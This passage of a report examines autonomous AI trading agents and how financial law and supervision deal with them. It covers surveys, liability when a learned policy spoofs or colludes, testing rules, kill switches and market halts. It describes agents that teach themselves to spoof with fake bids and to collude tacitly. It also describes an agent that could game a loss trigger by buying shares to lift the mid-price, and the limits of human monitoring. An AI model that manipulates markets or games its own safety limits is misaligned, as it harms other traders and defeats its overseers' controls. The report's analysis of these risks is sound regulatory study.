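Very few of these agents trade. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report, says JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

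JPMorgan's position seems to conflict with its use of the learned execution program LOXM. The likely explanation is that LOXM only chooses how to fill orders that someone else has decided on. A bank can therefore truthfully say that AI does not decide what it trades, even though a learned program sets the price and timing of many orders. The bank may not count such a program as an "agent" in a survey.

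Other surveys give much higher numbers. CIO Dive cites a June report from the Cloud Security Alliance in which 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58 per cent of all the firms, compared with 2 per cent for broad autonomy in the UK survey. The samples differ, but the broad meaning of "autonomy" probably accounts for much of the gap, since even an agent that is only allowed to reset passwords has some. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, warn that claims of adoption deserve scepticism because the term has no clear definition.

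In November 2026, traders told the trade publication Risk.net that agentic traders were a long way off, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in this forecast, but the survey supports their account of the present, as does Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor. In *Agents of change*, she said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

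Experiments have gone further than firms. In Alpha Arena, a series of four public contests, eight language models each received $10,000 per contest to trade US technology stocks for two weeks. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the combined portfolio lost about a third of its capital and that only six of the 32 results showed a profit. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another 1,418. The losses are weak evidence about newer models, and 32 results from a few short periods are not independent. The spread in behaviour matters more here, because it shows how hard it is to predict what such an agent will do from its instructions alone.

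The Bank of England is also working with the Bank for International Settlements to study AI agents as portfolio managers, but according to Business Quarter, that project uses simulated markets.

The hydrologist's platform does have live authority, since it places real bets around the clock without supervision. CNA also relays a report that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market, are bots, though some of these could be ordinary scripts. A survey of regulated firms would miss all of these, so the most autonomous systems may already operate outside the firms that regulators question. However, one person's account and a second-hand count are weak evidence of how widespread such systems are.

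### A new legal category, or the existing rules?

The UK kept MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading when it left the EU, but it has no counterpart to the AI Act. Its officials disagree about whether that is enough. The head of the FCA told members of parliament in October 2026 that his priority was to make full use of the regulator's existing powers. In November, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued that AI agents revive an old problem of delegation, that someone acting on another's behalf may pursue different aims. Legal 500 reports that he wanted good governance and compliance with current regulations, and did not call for new ones. Four UK regulators took a similar position on consumers' personal agents, stating that autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys the agent.

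Hall's comparison is somewhat persuasive. Human traders also set subgoals, keep learning and react unpredictably, and financial law has long dealt with fund managers delegating to them. But a software agent, unlike a human trader, can send thousands of orders a minute, and a firm can run a hundred identical copies of it.

Most regulated firms in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. They have an interest in avoiding such rules, and their other comments weaken their case. Several said that firms could not keep validating models in the traditional way, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs. Participants also questioned whether keeping a "human in the loop" is still workable with agents.

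Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person is unlikely to be able to review every action an agent takes. She suggested that more sophisticated governance might be needed, but did not propose a new legal category. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that members of parliament had already criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see approach".

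The hydrologist goes furthest, calling for mandatory registration of every autonomous trading system, however little money it controls, and arguing that a $10,000 bot adds to the risk of correlated trading in the same way as a $10 million one. The mechanism may be the same, but it would take a thousand of the small bots, all trading alike, to match the large one. A register would also need a test for autonomy. A test based on continued learning would miss a frozen policy that had learned to spoof, while one based on the absence of human approval for each order would include the even schedule.

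The case for a separate category of "autonomous agent" is therefore weak so far. MiFID II's definition already includes all five systems whenever they send their own orders in financial instruments. Its main weakness is that it groups a fixed schedule with a program that rewrites its own strategy. Legislators could correct that by attaching extra duties to particular features, such as learning after deployment. The extra duties would still not cover the hydrologist, because MiFID II's duties on algorithmic trading fall mainly on investment firms and members of trading venues.

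## Who answers when a learned strategy breaks the rules

Suppose a firm trains an agent to trade futures only for profit, and the agent learns to spoof with large bids, as Byrd's agent did. Nobody at the firm asked for this or knew about it when live trading began. A regulator has to find a person or company whose own conduct broke a rule, because it can't fine the agent.

Who answers for a learned strategy that breaks a rule depends on the state of mind the rule requires, which US lawyers call scienter. Some rules require intent, while others require only recklessness (ignoring an obvious danger) or negligence (taking less care than a reasonable firm would). Under strict liability, state of mind doesn't matter.

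### The US ban on spoofing

The Commodity Exchange Act, which governs US futures markets, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ...". Under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) guidance *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), a spoofer must act with some degree of intent beyond recklessness, so accidental, negligent and reckless trading fall outside the ban. A federal court in Illinois quoted this passage in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al*. Byrd noted that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may therefore not be a violation.

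In other respects the ban is broad. Trade associations asked the CFTC to require proof that the trader meant to manipulate the market, but it refused, so it has to prove only that the trader intended to cancel the order. A single order can be enough, and a partial fill is no defence. Cancelling an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade remains legal. The CFTC looks at the market context and the trader's pattern of orders and fills to tell legal cancellations from illegal ones.

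This works for human traders because the pattern of orders is evidence of what the trader planned, and the company answers for what its employees do at work. The learned agent would leave the same pattern, but it would be evidence only of how the policy behaves. No employee would have had an intent that the company could answer for, and the Act applies to a "person", which software is not.

It is unclear what intent would mean for the policy itself. A Q-learning agent chooses one action at a time, so when it places a bid, it has no stored plan to cancel the bid. However, its estimated value for placing the bid already includes the profit from selling and cancelling later.

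### Other US rules

The same section of the Act prohibits intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the exchange determines the settlement price. According to the CFTC, even unfilled bids can break this rule, because they can send false signals to other traders. Recklessness is not enough to make an agent's midday spoofing a violation, but it may be enough in the closing minutes. The closing-period rule would also suit a benchmark manipulator like the one Shearer and Rauterberg simulated, which moved prices with real trades and did not rely on cancelling orders.

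A separate anti-fraud rule, CFTC Rule 180.1, covers manipulative devices used intentionally or recklessly. *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, by Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein, describes the reforms that included this rule as dramatic. If the agent traded shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could use a similar rule, 10b-5, and US courts generally accept recklessness under that rule too. Under either rule, the regulator would still have to prove that the orders were deceptive and that somebody at the firm was reckless.

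The CFTC's guidance sets a high standard for recklessness, describing it as conduct so careless that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. A firm might meet that standard if it gave its agent the power to place and cancel orders, saw unusually large profits and never checked where they came from. Since Byrd published his experiment in 2022, it has also been harder for a firm to claim that nobody could have foreseen the problem. But a firm that tested for spoofing with a reasonable detector and missed it was probably not reckless.

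CFTC Rule 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their trading diligently. The CFTC can bring a case for poor supervision without proving intent or first proving that anyone spoofed, so this is probably the easiest US case to prove against the firm in this example. The rule covers only firms that have to register with the CFTC, and some firms that trade only their own money do not.

### The EU and UK test of effect

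Article 12 (*Market manipulation*) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers any order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, regardless of intent. A firm can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The article explicitly includes algorithmic trading and the cancellation of orders. The UK kept almost the same wording when it left the EU.

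France's highest administrative court took a similar approach in a 2021 decision about the energy trader Vitol. According to *Market manipulation prohibition under REMIT*, a guide to the EU's energy-market rules, the court confirmed that a likely false or misleading signal is enough to establish manipulation. The decision concerned a separate regulation, but its definition of manipulation is closely related.

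The firm's agent would probably fail this test, since its bids led other traders to raise their prices. Intent matters again when authorities set a penalty, because they consider the firm's degree of responsibility. EU countries are required to criminalise manipulation only when it is intentional and serious, and the main UK offence requires an intention to create a misleading impression.

It is harder to decide whether a signal is false, because traders cancel most orders for ordinary reasons. *Annex I* to the UK regulation lists indicators that the regulator must consider, such as orders that change the visible book and are removed before they trade, but none of them is conclusive. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) treats its examples of suspicious practices in the same way. Its description of spoofing mentions orders that the trader has no intention of executing, so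 intent remains part of the EU rules too.

Investigators could avoid this problem by testing a frozen policy. A bid signals that the bidder is willing to buy at that price, so it is misleading if the bidder would withdraw it as soon as a sale became likely. An investigator can't rerun a human trader's decisions, but could run the policy in 100 simulated markets where sellers approach its bids. If it withdrew the bids in 98 of them, they were hardly genuine offers. The result would be convincing only if the simulated sellers behaved realistically.

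The table applies these rules to four versions of the firm. No court has decided such a case, so the entries are judgements.

| What the firm knew | US spoofing ban | US rules that cover recklessness | EU and UK civil rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tested for spoofing and found none | Probably no breach | Probably no breach | Probable breach, lower penalty |
| It never checked how the agent made money | Probably no breach | Possible breach | Probable breach |
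| Its tests showed the pattern, and it went live anyway | Probable breach | Probable breach | Probable breach, higher penalty |
| It ignored a complaint from the exchange | Probable breach from then on | Probable breach from then on | Probable breach, higher penalty |

### The argument that these rules will fail

*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that autonomous agents could discover old and new forms of market abuse without being told to. Their developers may be unable to predict or fully understand what the agents do, so liability based on intent and causation could "cease to function". *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?* (Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman) makes a similar case against intent-based rules.

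Practising lawyers take much the same view. Joseph Hall, a partner at a US law firm, wrote in Davis Polk's series *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) that manipulation law has always centred on someone who intends to mislead the market. Peterson and Nolette (2025) report in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* that US enforcement authorities consider their existing powers adequate, but both writers doubt this, above all for criminal cases.

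The argument about intent is strong where the US spoofing ban is the only rule available. The argument about causation is weaker, because the firm can still see which orders an opaque policy sent and can replay the policy if it is frozen. It is hard to show that those orders, rather than news or other traders, moved the price, but it is just as hard when a person sent them.

Even under a test based on effect, regulators still have to detect the manipulation. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that EU enforcement may fail to deter manipulation by AI systems, partly because detection is hard across fragmented markets. If regulators catch one manipulator in ten, a fine has to exceed ten times the profit to make manipulation unprofitable on average. A firm that doesn't know its agent spoofs can't make that calculation, but the prospect of a large fine still gives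 it a reason to check.

### Inferring intent from design and testing

One reply is that people leave evidence of their intent when they build a program. Michael Coscia, a high-frequency trader who used software to place and cancel his orders, was convicted under the spoofing ban in 2015, according to Columbia Law School's blog on markets. The programmer who wrote the software testified about what Coscia had asked for, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017.

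A learned agent has no such instructions, but it does have a reward function, a list of permitted actions, training logs and test reports. A reward function that includes a bonus for moving the price would be strong evidence of intent, but one that rewards only profit is weak evidence because honest firms use it too.

Test results matter more, because once a report shows that the agent cancels nearly all its large bids after selling, anyone who approves the agent for live trading knows what those bids are for. This knowledge goes beyond recklessness, so it plausibly satisfies the CFTC's standard, although a defence lawyer would argue that expecting a cancellation is different from intending one. US courts can also treat someone as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

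This reply gives firms a reason not to check for spoofing, because running a detector creates evidence against them. A firm that never looks can say that it didn't know, and the doctrine of wilful blindness covers only people who already had suspicions.

### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence standard would remove that advantage, since failing to look could itself be the violation. In *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, Choudhuri contrasts scienter with the negligence standard under section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers false statements in the documents for a share offering. It is hard to decide how much testing a reasonable firm would do. A detector trained on one style of spoofing can miss another, and few firms publish how they test their agents.

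A US bill from 2023 went further. According to Choudhuri, it proposed strict liability for those who deploy AI systems, unless they took reasonable steps to prevent the harm. That exception makes the proposal close to negligence, but it moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the firm, which matters when the firm has all the training records.

The section of the Act that bans spoofing already imposes liability without intent for another offense. It prohibits buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. The CFTC treats this as a violation whatever the trader intended, though it says it does not plan to pursue someone for a single accidental trade. This rule is easy to apply because it only requires comparing two prices. A spoofing rule without intent would need an equally clear description of the forbidden orders, but "orders cancelled before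 execution" would cover most orders in the market.

Congress has also authorised the CFTC to write rules against other trading practices that disrupt "fair and equitable trading". The CFTC could therefore try to require firms to test for such patterns, or prohibit some of them, without a new statute.

### Developer, firm or trader

In the example, one firm trained the agent, owned the account and collected the profit, so it is the obvious defendant. Suppose instead that a software company chose the reward and trained the agent, the firm licensed the agent and set its limits, and a trader switched it on each morning. The software company may never have seen the live orders, and the trader may never have seen the training results.

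US law has no settled answer. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) discusses a related question, whether the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses an agent to the public counts as the investment adviser. It says the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation. According to Davis Polk's summary of the final article in his series, Hall prefers prompt action by Congress to that kind of trial and error.

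Criminal cases against developers are hard to win even when a person designed the strategy. US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar in 2018 over software his company wrote for Navinder Sarao, a trader who admitted spoofing. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. A developer whose agent taught itself to spoof would have a stronger defence, unless the developer knew from tests that the agent was spoofing.

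The EU rule applies first to whoever placed the orders, usually the firm. It can also cover individuals who took part in the firm's decision to trade. A manager who approved the agent for live use might be covered, but a programmer who only maintained the data feed probably would not be.

If the firm pays a fine, it can try to recover the money from the software developer under their contract. This gives the developer a reason to test properly, if it can afford to pay and the contract doesn't exclude such claims.

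### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a different gap from manipulation law. If several firms train agents separately and the agents learn to collude by trading cautiously, as the speculators did in the market built by Dou and colleagues, the firms probably break neither the main US prohibition nor its EU counterpart. The US rule, section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The EU rule, Article 101, requires an agreement, a concerted practice or a decision by an association of firms. Article 101 does not require intent, because an agreement can be illegal for its effects alone. But a company may observe its rivals and adapt to them independently, even if prices stay high as a result.

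Evidence about design could again change the answer, because if the firms agreed to use the same algorithm in order to restrain their trading, that agreement could be illegal even though the agents never communicated. Buying from the same supplier is weaker evidence of such an agreement. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, alleging that competing landlords had shared private data through its product. Agents that learn only from public prices do not share private data.

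Manipulation law may cover some of what competition law misses. The agents that start a bubble together and sell to trend followers could push the price to an artificial level, which Article 12 also prohibits, whether or not the agents had an agreement. Cautious trading is much harder to bring under that article because withholding an order gives no false signal.

### Official statements and cases

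The Dutch markets authority (AFM) warned in an April report that AI-driven trading can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, and it also announced closer supervision of algorithmic trading (TradeInformer, *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*, 2026).

In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading that includes a section on AI. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm that defends itself by calling its agent a black box would therefore be admitting that it didn't meet supervisors' expectations.

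No regulator or prosecutor appears to have publicly brought a manipulation case over a strategy that a program taught itself. Hall (2026) wrote in September that his articles earlier in the summer had treated such strategies as hypothetical. Learned spoofing could still be happening in live markets without a known case, because a regulator sees the orders but may never learn how the program that sent them was made. A firm that settles a spoofing charge also has little reason to disclose that its agent learned the strategy on its own.

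## Testing duties, trading limits and shutdown powers

Manipulation law punishes misleading orders after they are sent. Other rules cover an agent from its first tests to its shutdown. The most detailed are in the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, which sets technical standards under MiFID II for investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept an almost identical text when it left the EU, and its bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, adds its own expectations, such as an inventory of every algorithm.

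The closest US rule is the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange and covers their clients' orders as well as their own. It does not cover futures, where the CFTC has left most of the details to the exchanges since 2020.

| Stage | EU | US share trading |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | RTS 6, Articles 5–7: tests for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading, away from the live market | No testing duty in Rule 15c3-5, but guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body |
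| Changes | Articles 5 and 11: a designated person authorises substantial updates and reviews material changes | FINRA guidance; people who design or significantly modify an algorithm must register |
| Limits before trading | Article 15: price collars, maximum order value and volume, a cap on messages | Rule 15c3-5: credit or capital thresholds, price and size checks, blocks on duplicate orders |
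| Monitoring | Article 16: alerts within five seconds | Rule 15c3-5: immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
| Kill function | Article 12: immediate cancellation of any or all unfilled orders | The broker must control the limits that block orders; the rule names no separate kill function |
| Exchange halts | MiFID II, Article 48: each venue must be able to halt trading after a sharp price move | A 15-minute halt after a 7 or 13 per cent fall in the S&P 500, except near the close; 20 per cent ends the day |
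| Records | Who changed the software, who approved it, when and how; high-frequency firms also keep order records for five years | Brokers report every order's history to a central audit trail |

These rules set the same duties for learned and handwritten policies, but some of those duties are much harder to carry out when the policy is learned.

### Can a test reveal manipulation?

Under RTS 6, an algorithm must not behave in an unintended manner. A learned policy has no specification to test against, so the developer has to write down what the agent must not do, such as cancelling nearly all its large bids after a sale, and then test for it.

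Testing outside the live market protects other traders, but the result then depends on the simulator. In historical replay, nobody reacts to fake orders, so a test of profits or price effects would not reveal the problem.

A test of order patterns might still catch a frozen policy that spoofs, but only if the policy completes the whole sequence of orders on the recorded data. Recorded prices can't rise in response to the agent's fake bids, so an agent like Byrd's may never reach its profit target and sell.

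The simulated traders therefore have to respond to the order book. Without the ten imbalance traders in Byrd's market, the same agent would have had almost nobody to mislead. But a harmless agent could appear to disrupt the market in a simulator that exaggerates price impact, as the generative models tested by Nigmatulin and colleagues did. A firm should investigate a bad result, but passing the test shows only that the agent did not mislead the traders in that simulator.

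RTS 6 also requires an annual stress test at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. This tests whether the systems can handle the load. A policy trained without any crashes can pass the test and still trade badly in a crash.

The rule on controlled deployment suits learned policies better. Before launch, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. This is similar to the small-capital stage described earlier. The rule does not help with a language model that only recommends trades for a person to enter, because the main testing duties cover algorithms that lead to order execution.

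### When retraining makes a new algorithm

RTS 6 requires approval for a "substantial update" but sets no numerical threshold for one. Retraining a policy may change only the network's weights and leave the code as it was, but the new weights can produce different trades, so comparing the old and new policies' behaviour is more informative than comparing their code.

A firm could run the old and retrained versions of an agent on the same market states and count how often they choose different actions. It should also repeat the manipulation tests on each retrained version, because a small average difference can still include manipulation. At 10,000 decisions a day, a difference of 0.1 per cent is 10 decisions, which is enough for a spoofing sequence.

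Each updated policy has to be compared with the last version that a person approved. A nightly update that changes 0.1 per cent of decisions looks trivial, but after 250 such updates the policy could differ from the approved version in up to 25 per cent of decisions.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act could serve as a model for regulating trading agents that keep learning. Under it, changes to a high-risk system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provision does not bind trading firms, but a supervisor could similarly let a firm approve a retraining procedure and the range of behaviour it may produce. Any version outside that range would need new approval.

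If a policy updates after every trade, nobody can review each change in time. On a strict reading of RTS 6, a firm could use such a policy only if no single update were substantial, but small updates can add up to a substantial change. A program could compare the current version with the approved one at short intervals and restore the approved weights if the two differ too much. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it still lets an untested version trade for a while.

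### Limits that do not depend on the policy

Price and size limits work for learned policies because they check the order itself, however it was chosen. They have to cover totals as well as single orders. Hafsi and Vittori's agent could order at most 80 shares at a time, worth $8,000 at a price of $100 per share. A limit of $10,000 per order would allow every such order, but a faulty agent that bought 80 shares every second could buy $28.8 million of shares in an hour. The credit and capital thresholds in Rule 15c3-5 and the position limits in RTS 6 address this problem.

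These limits do little against spoofing. Byrd's agent placed bids of ordinary size slightly below the market price, which would have passed both a price collar and a size limit. A cap on messages might restrict an agent that keeps moving its bids, but a tight cap would also restrict honest market makers, which update their quotes all day.

RTS 6 also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person restarts it. With a script, the firm can count how often a rule has been triggered, but a learned policy makes one long series of decisions, so the firm has to define what counts as a repetition.

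Limits that a firm adds after training can cause new problems. Suppose an agent has learned to leave 5,000 shares for one final order, and the live system blocks orders above 1,000. The agent misses its deadline because its simulator did not include this limit. Training with the live limits avoids this, although the agent may then learn to trade right up to them.

### Can a person intervene in time?

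Suppose a monitoring system takes the full five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert, and a trader needs another 25 seconds to understand it and press the shutdown button. In those 30 seconds, an agent that decides once a second and places orders of 80 shares can trade at most 2,400 shares. A program that sends 1,000 orders a second sends 30,000 orders in the same time. A person can supervise the slower agent, but automatic limits have to contain the damage from the faster program until someone responds.

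Finding a fault can take far longer than reacting to it. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, and that server began sending many unwanted orders. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse. The SEC later brought a case against the firm, its first under the market access rule.

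Knight's staff could read its handwritten code. Staff are even less likely to find the cause of a fault in a neural network while orders are going out, so it is safer to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

The kill function cancels unfilled orders but does not close positions. If a market-making agent is short 10,000 shares when someone stops it, and the price then rises by $2, the firm loses $20,000 while no program manages the position. The firm needs a person or a simple script ready to take over.

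An automatic trigger can also affect what an agent learns. Suppose the system stops an agent at a loss of $50,000, and training ends the episode there. The agent then has a reason to take less risk, as intended. But if the system values the agent's inventory at the mid-price, the agent can also stay under the limit by buying a few more shares to push that price up. A trigger based on what the whole position would fetch if sold immediately would remove much of this incentive.

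### Records, and what the AI Act adds

After a shutdown, an investigator can replay a frozen policy only if the firm kept its exact weights, its inputs and the rescaling applied to them, and any random numbers it used. Change records under RTS 6 name the person who made each change. If the policy changed itself, the most useful entry is the name of the person who approved the learning procedure.

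A policy that keeps learning needs a saved copy of each version. For small networks, these copies take little storage. Hafsi and Vittori's network had fewer than 2,000 weights, or about 8 kilobytes at four bytes each, so saving a copy after each of 1,800 decisions would take less than 15 megabytes. A language model with billions of weights would need a different approach, such as storing only the changes.

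The AI Act adds very little to the rules on trading. Its list of high-risk uses in finance omits trading and covers only individuals' creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and appear to have left trading off the list. If legislators added it, developers would have to design each system so that a person could oversee and stop it, a requirement that overlaps with the kill function in RTS 6.

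The original Act also required firms to make sure that staff who work with AI understand it. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to replace that duty with official encouragement. Either version adds little to RTS 6, which already requires firms to employ enough staff with the skills to manage their algorithms. Suppliers of general-purpose language models have separate duties, but these do not require tests of how a model trades.

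### What supervisors said in 2026

The rules above mostly concern individual firms. In her speech of 30 June, Breeden argued that the question had broadened to whether the financial system as a whole can "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI models. She raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a subject for simulations and did not propose a trigger or a new legal power.

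Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. The reward function might, for example, include a penalty for selling when prices fall sharply. If only one firm adopted the penalty, it would lose money to rivals that sold first, so the penalty would probably have to apply to all firms. Simple penalties are often misspecified, and this one would also discourage a fund from selling to repay its investors.

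The Bank of England had already told MPs in April that it disagreed with their description of its approach as "wait-and-see", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It said it was running scenarios and simulations, focusing on herding.

The main simulation is *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026), a joint project of the Bank of England, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. It will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. Its aims, according to the project outline, include studying amplification under stress and interventions that shape behaviour. The project launched on 4 June, and its announcement contains no results. Because it studies how managers allocate portfolios, its results may have little bearing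 on reinforcement learning agents that send orders to an order book every second.

On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. Business Quarter describes 12 practices in areas including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The FSB cannot impose them. The areas listed concern how individual institutions run their systems.

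In November, Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A year earlier, he had told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). The two statements are compatible because the later one concerns what agents could do. In 2024, Hall had also said that some trading algorithms "could learn behaviour which actively amplifies shocks" (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*).

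Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, also said on 16 November that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 says recent incidents showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The remark is about AI agents in general, and the report's summary links it to cyber and operational risks. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to increase as firms give agents more authority.

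The committee also recognised that agents could put pressure on markets even when each one works as intended. This is the strongest reason to look beyond kill functions at individual firms. If 50 agents sell for the same sound reason, no firm sees a malfunction, so none has a reason to use its kill function.

### The case for a market-wide halt

A halt can break a chain in which each sale triggers the next. On 6 May 2010, during a sudden crash in US markets, an automatic pause stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The price stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover. We can't tell from one episode how much of the recovery was due to the pause, but it suggests that even a short halt can be useful when programs do most of the trading.

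That pause responded to conditions in the order book, and existing circuit breakers respond to prices. A halt for "faulty AI models" would require identifying the cause within seconds, but a rush of sales by faulty agents can look much like a reasonable response to terrible news. Orders on EU exchanges already carry a code for the algorithm behind them, but the code does not show whether the algorithm learned its behaviour through training. Regulators could require that information, which would also let them stop only the trained agents.

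A selective halt could still sharply reduce liquidity. Suppose buyers are bidding for 10,000 shares near the current price, and learned market makers are bidding for 6,000 of them. If the halt removes those market makers' bids, a sale of 5,000 shares uses up the remaining bids for 4,000 and pushes the price down further. A complete halt avoids that fall, but a fund that needs cash then cannot sell at all.

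Trading halts also prevent traders from adjusting their hedges. For example, a dealer who has sold call options on 100,000 shares might hold 50,000 shares to offset the risk. The price then falls far enough that the dealer should hold only 30,000, but trading stops before the dealer can sell the other 20,000. If the market reopens $3 lower, those 20,000 shares have lost $60,000, and the dealer has to sell them alongside everyone else in the same position.

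Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which economists call the magnet effect. An agent that estimates a 20 per cent chance of a halt, and a 3 per cent loss if caught in one, expects to lose 0.6 per cent on average by waiting. Selling now at a cost of 0.2 per cent is therefore better, and each such sale makes the halt more likely. An agent trained in a simulator with a known halt threshold can learn from its rewards to sell early, and agents with similar training may all start selling at about the same price.

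China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. Its new circuit breaker paused share trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reopened after the first pause and reached the second threshold within minutes. The regulator suspended the scheme that day. The thresholds were unusually close together and the market was already weak, so the episode is better evidence against that design than against halts in general.

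A halt may also move the selling elsewhere when a company's shares trade in several countries, or when its options and futures trade on a different exchange. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has called for international cooperation on testing new AI models for a similar reason, that "AI does not stop at the borders" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*).

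Given these drawbacks, short halts triggered by market conditions are easier to justify than a separate AI switch. Regulators cannot yet tell learned agents from rule-based programs in the order flow, and a switch that stops everyone for an uncertain reason could do more damage than the agents. Auctions are less drastic than halts. Many European exchanges already collect orders for a few minutes after a sharp price move and match them at a single price. A dealer can then adjust a hedge, and being a few milliseconds faster brings almost no advantage. An agent that has traded only in a continuous market has no experience of auctions, so a firm would have to include them in its training or withdraw it until normal trading resumes.
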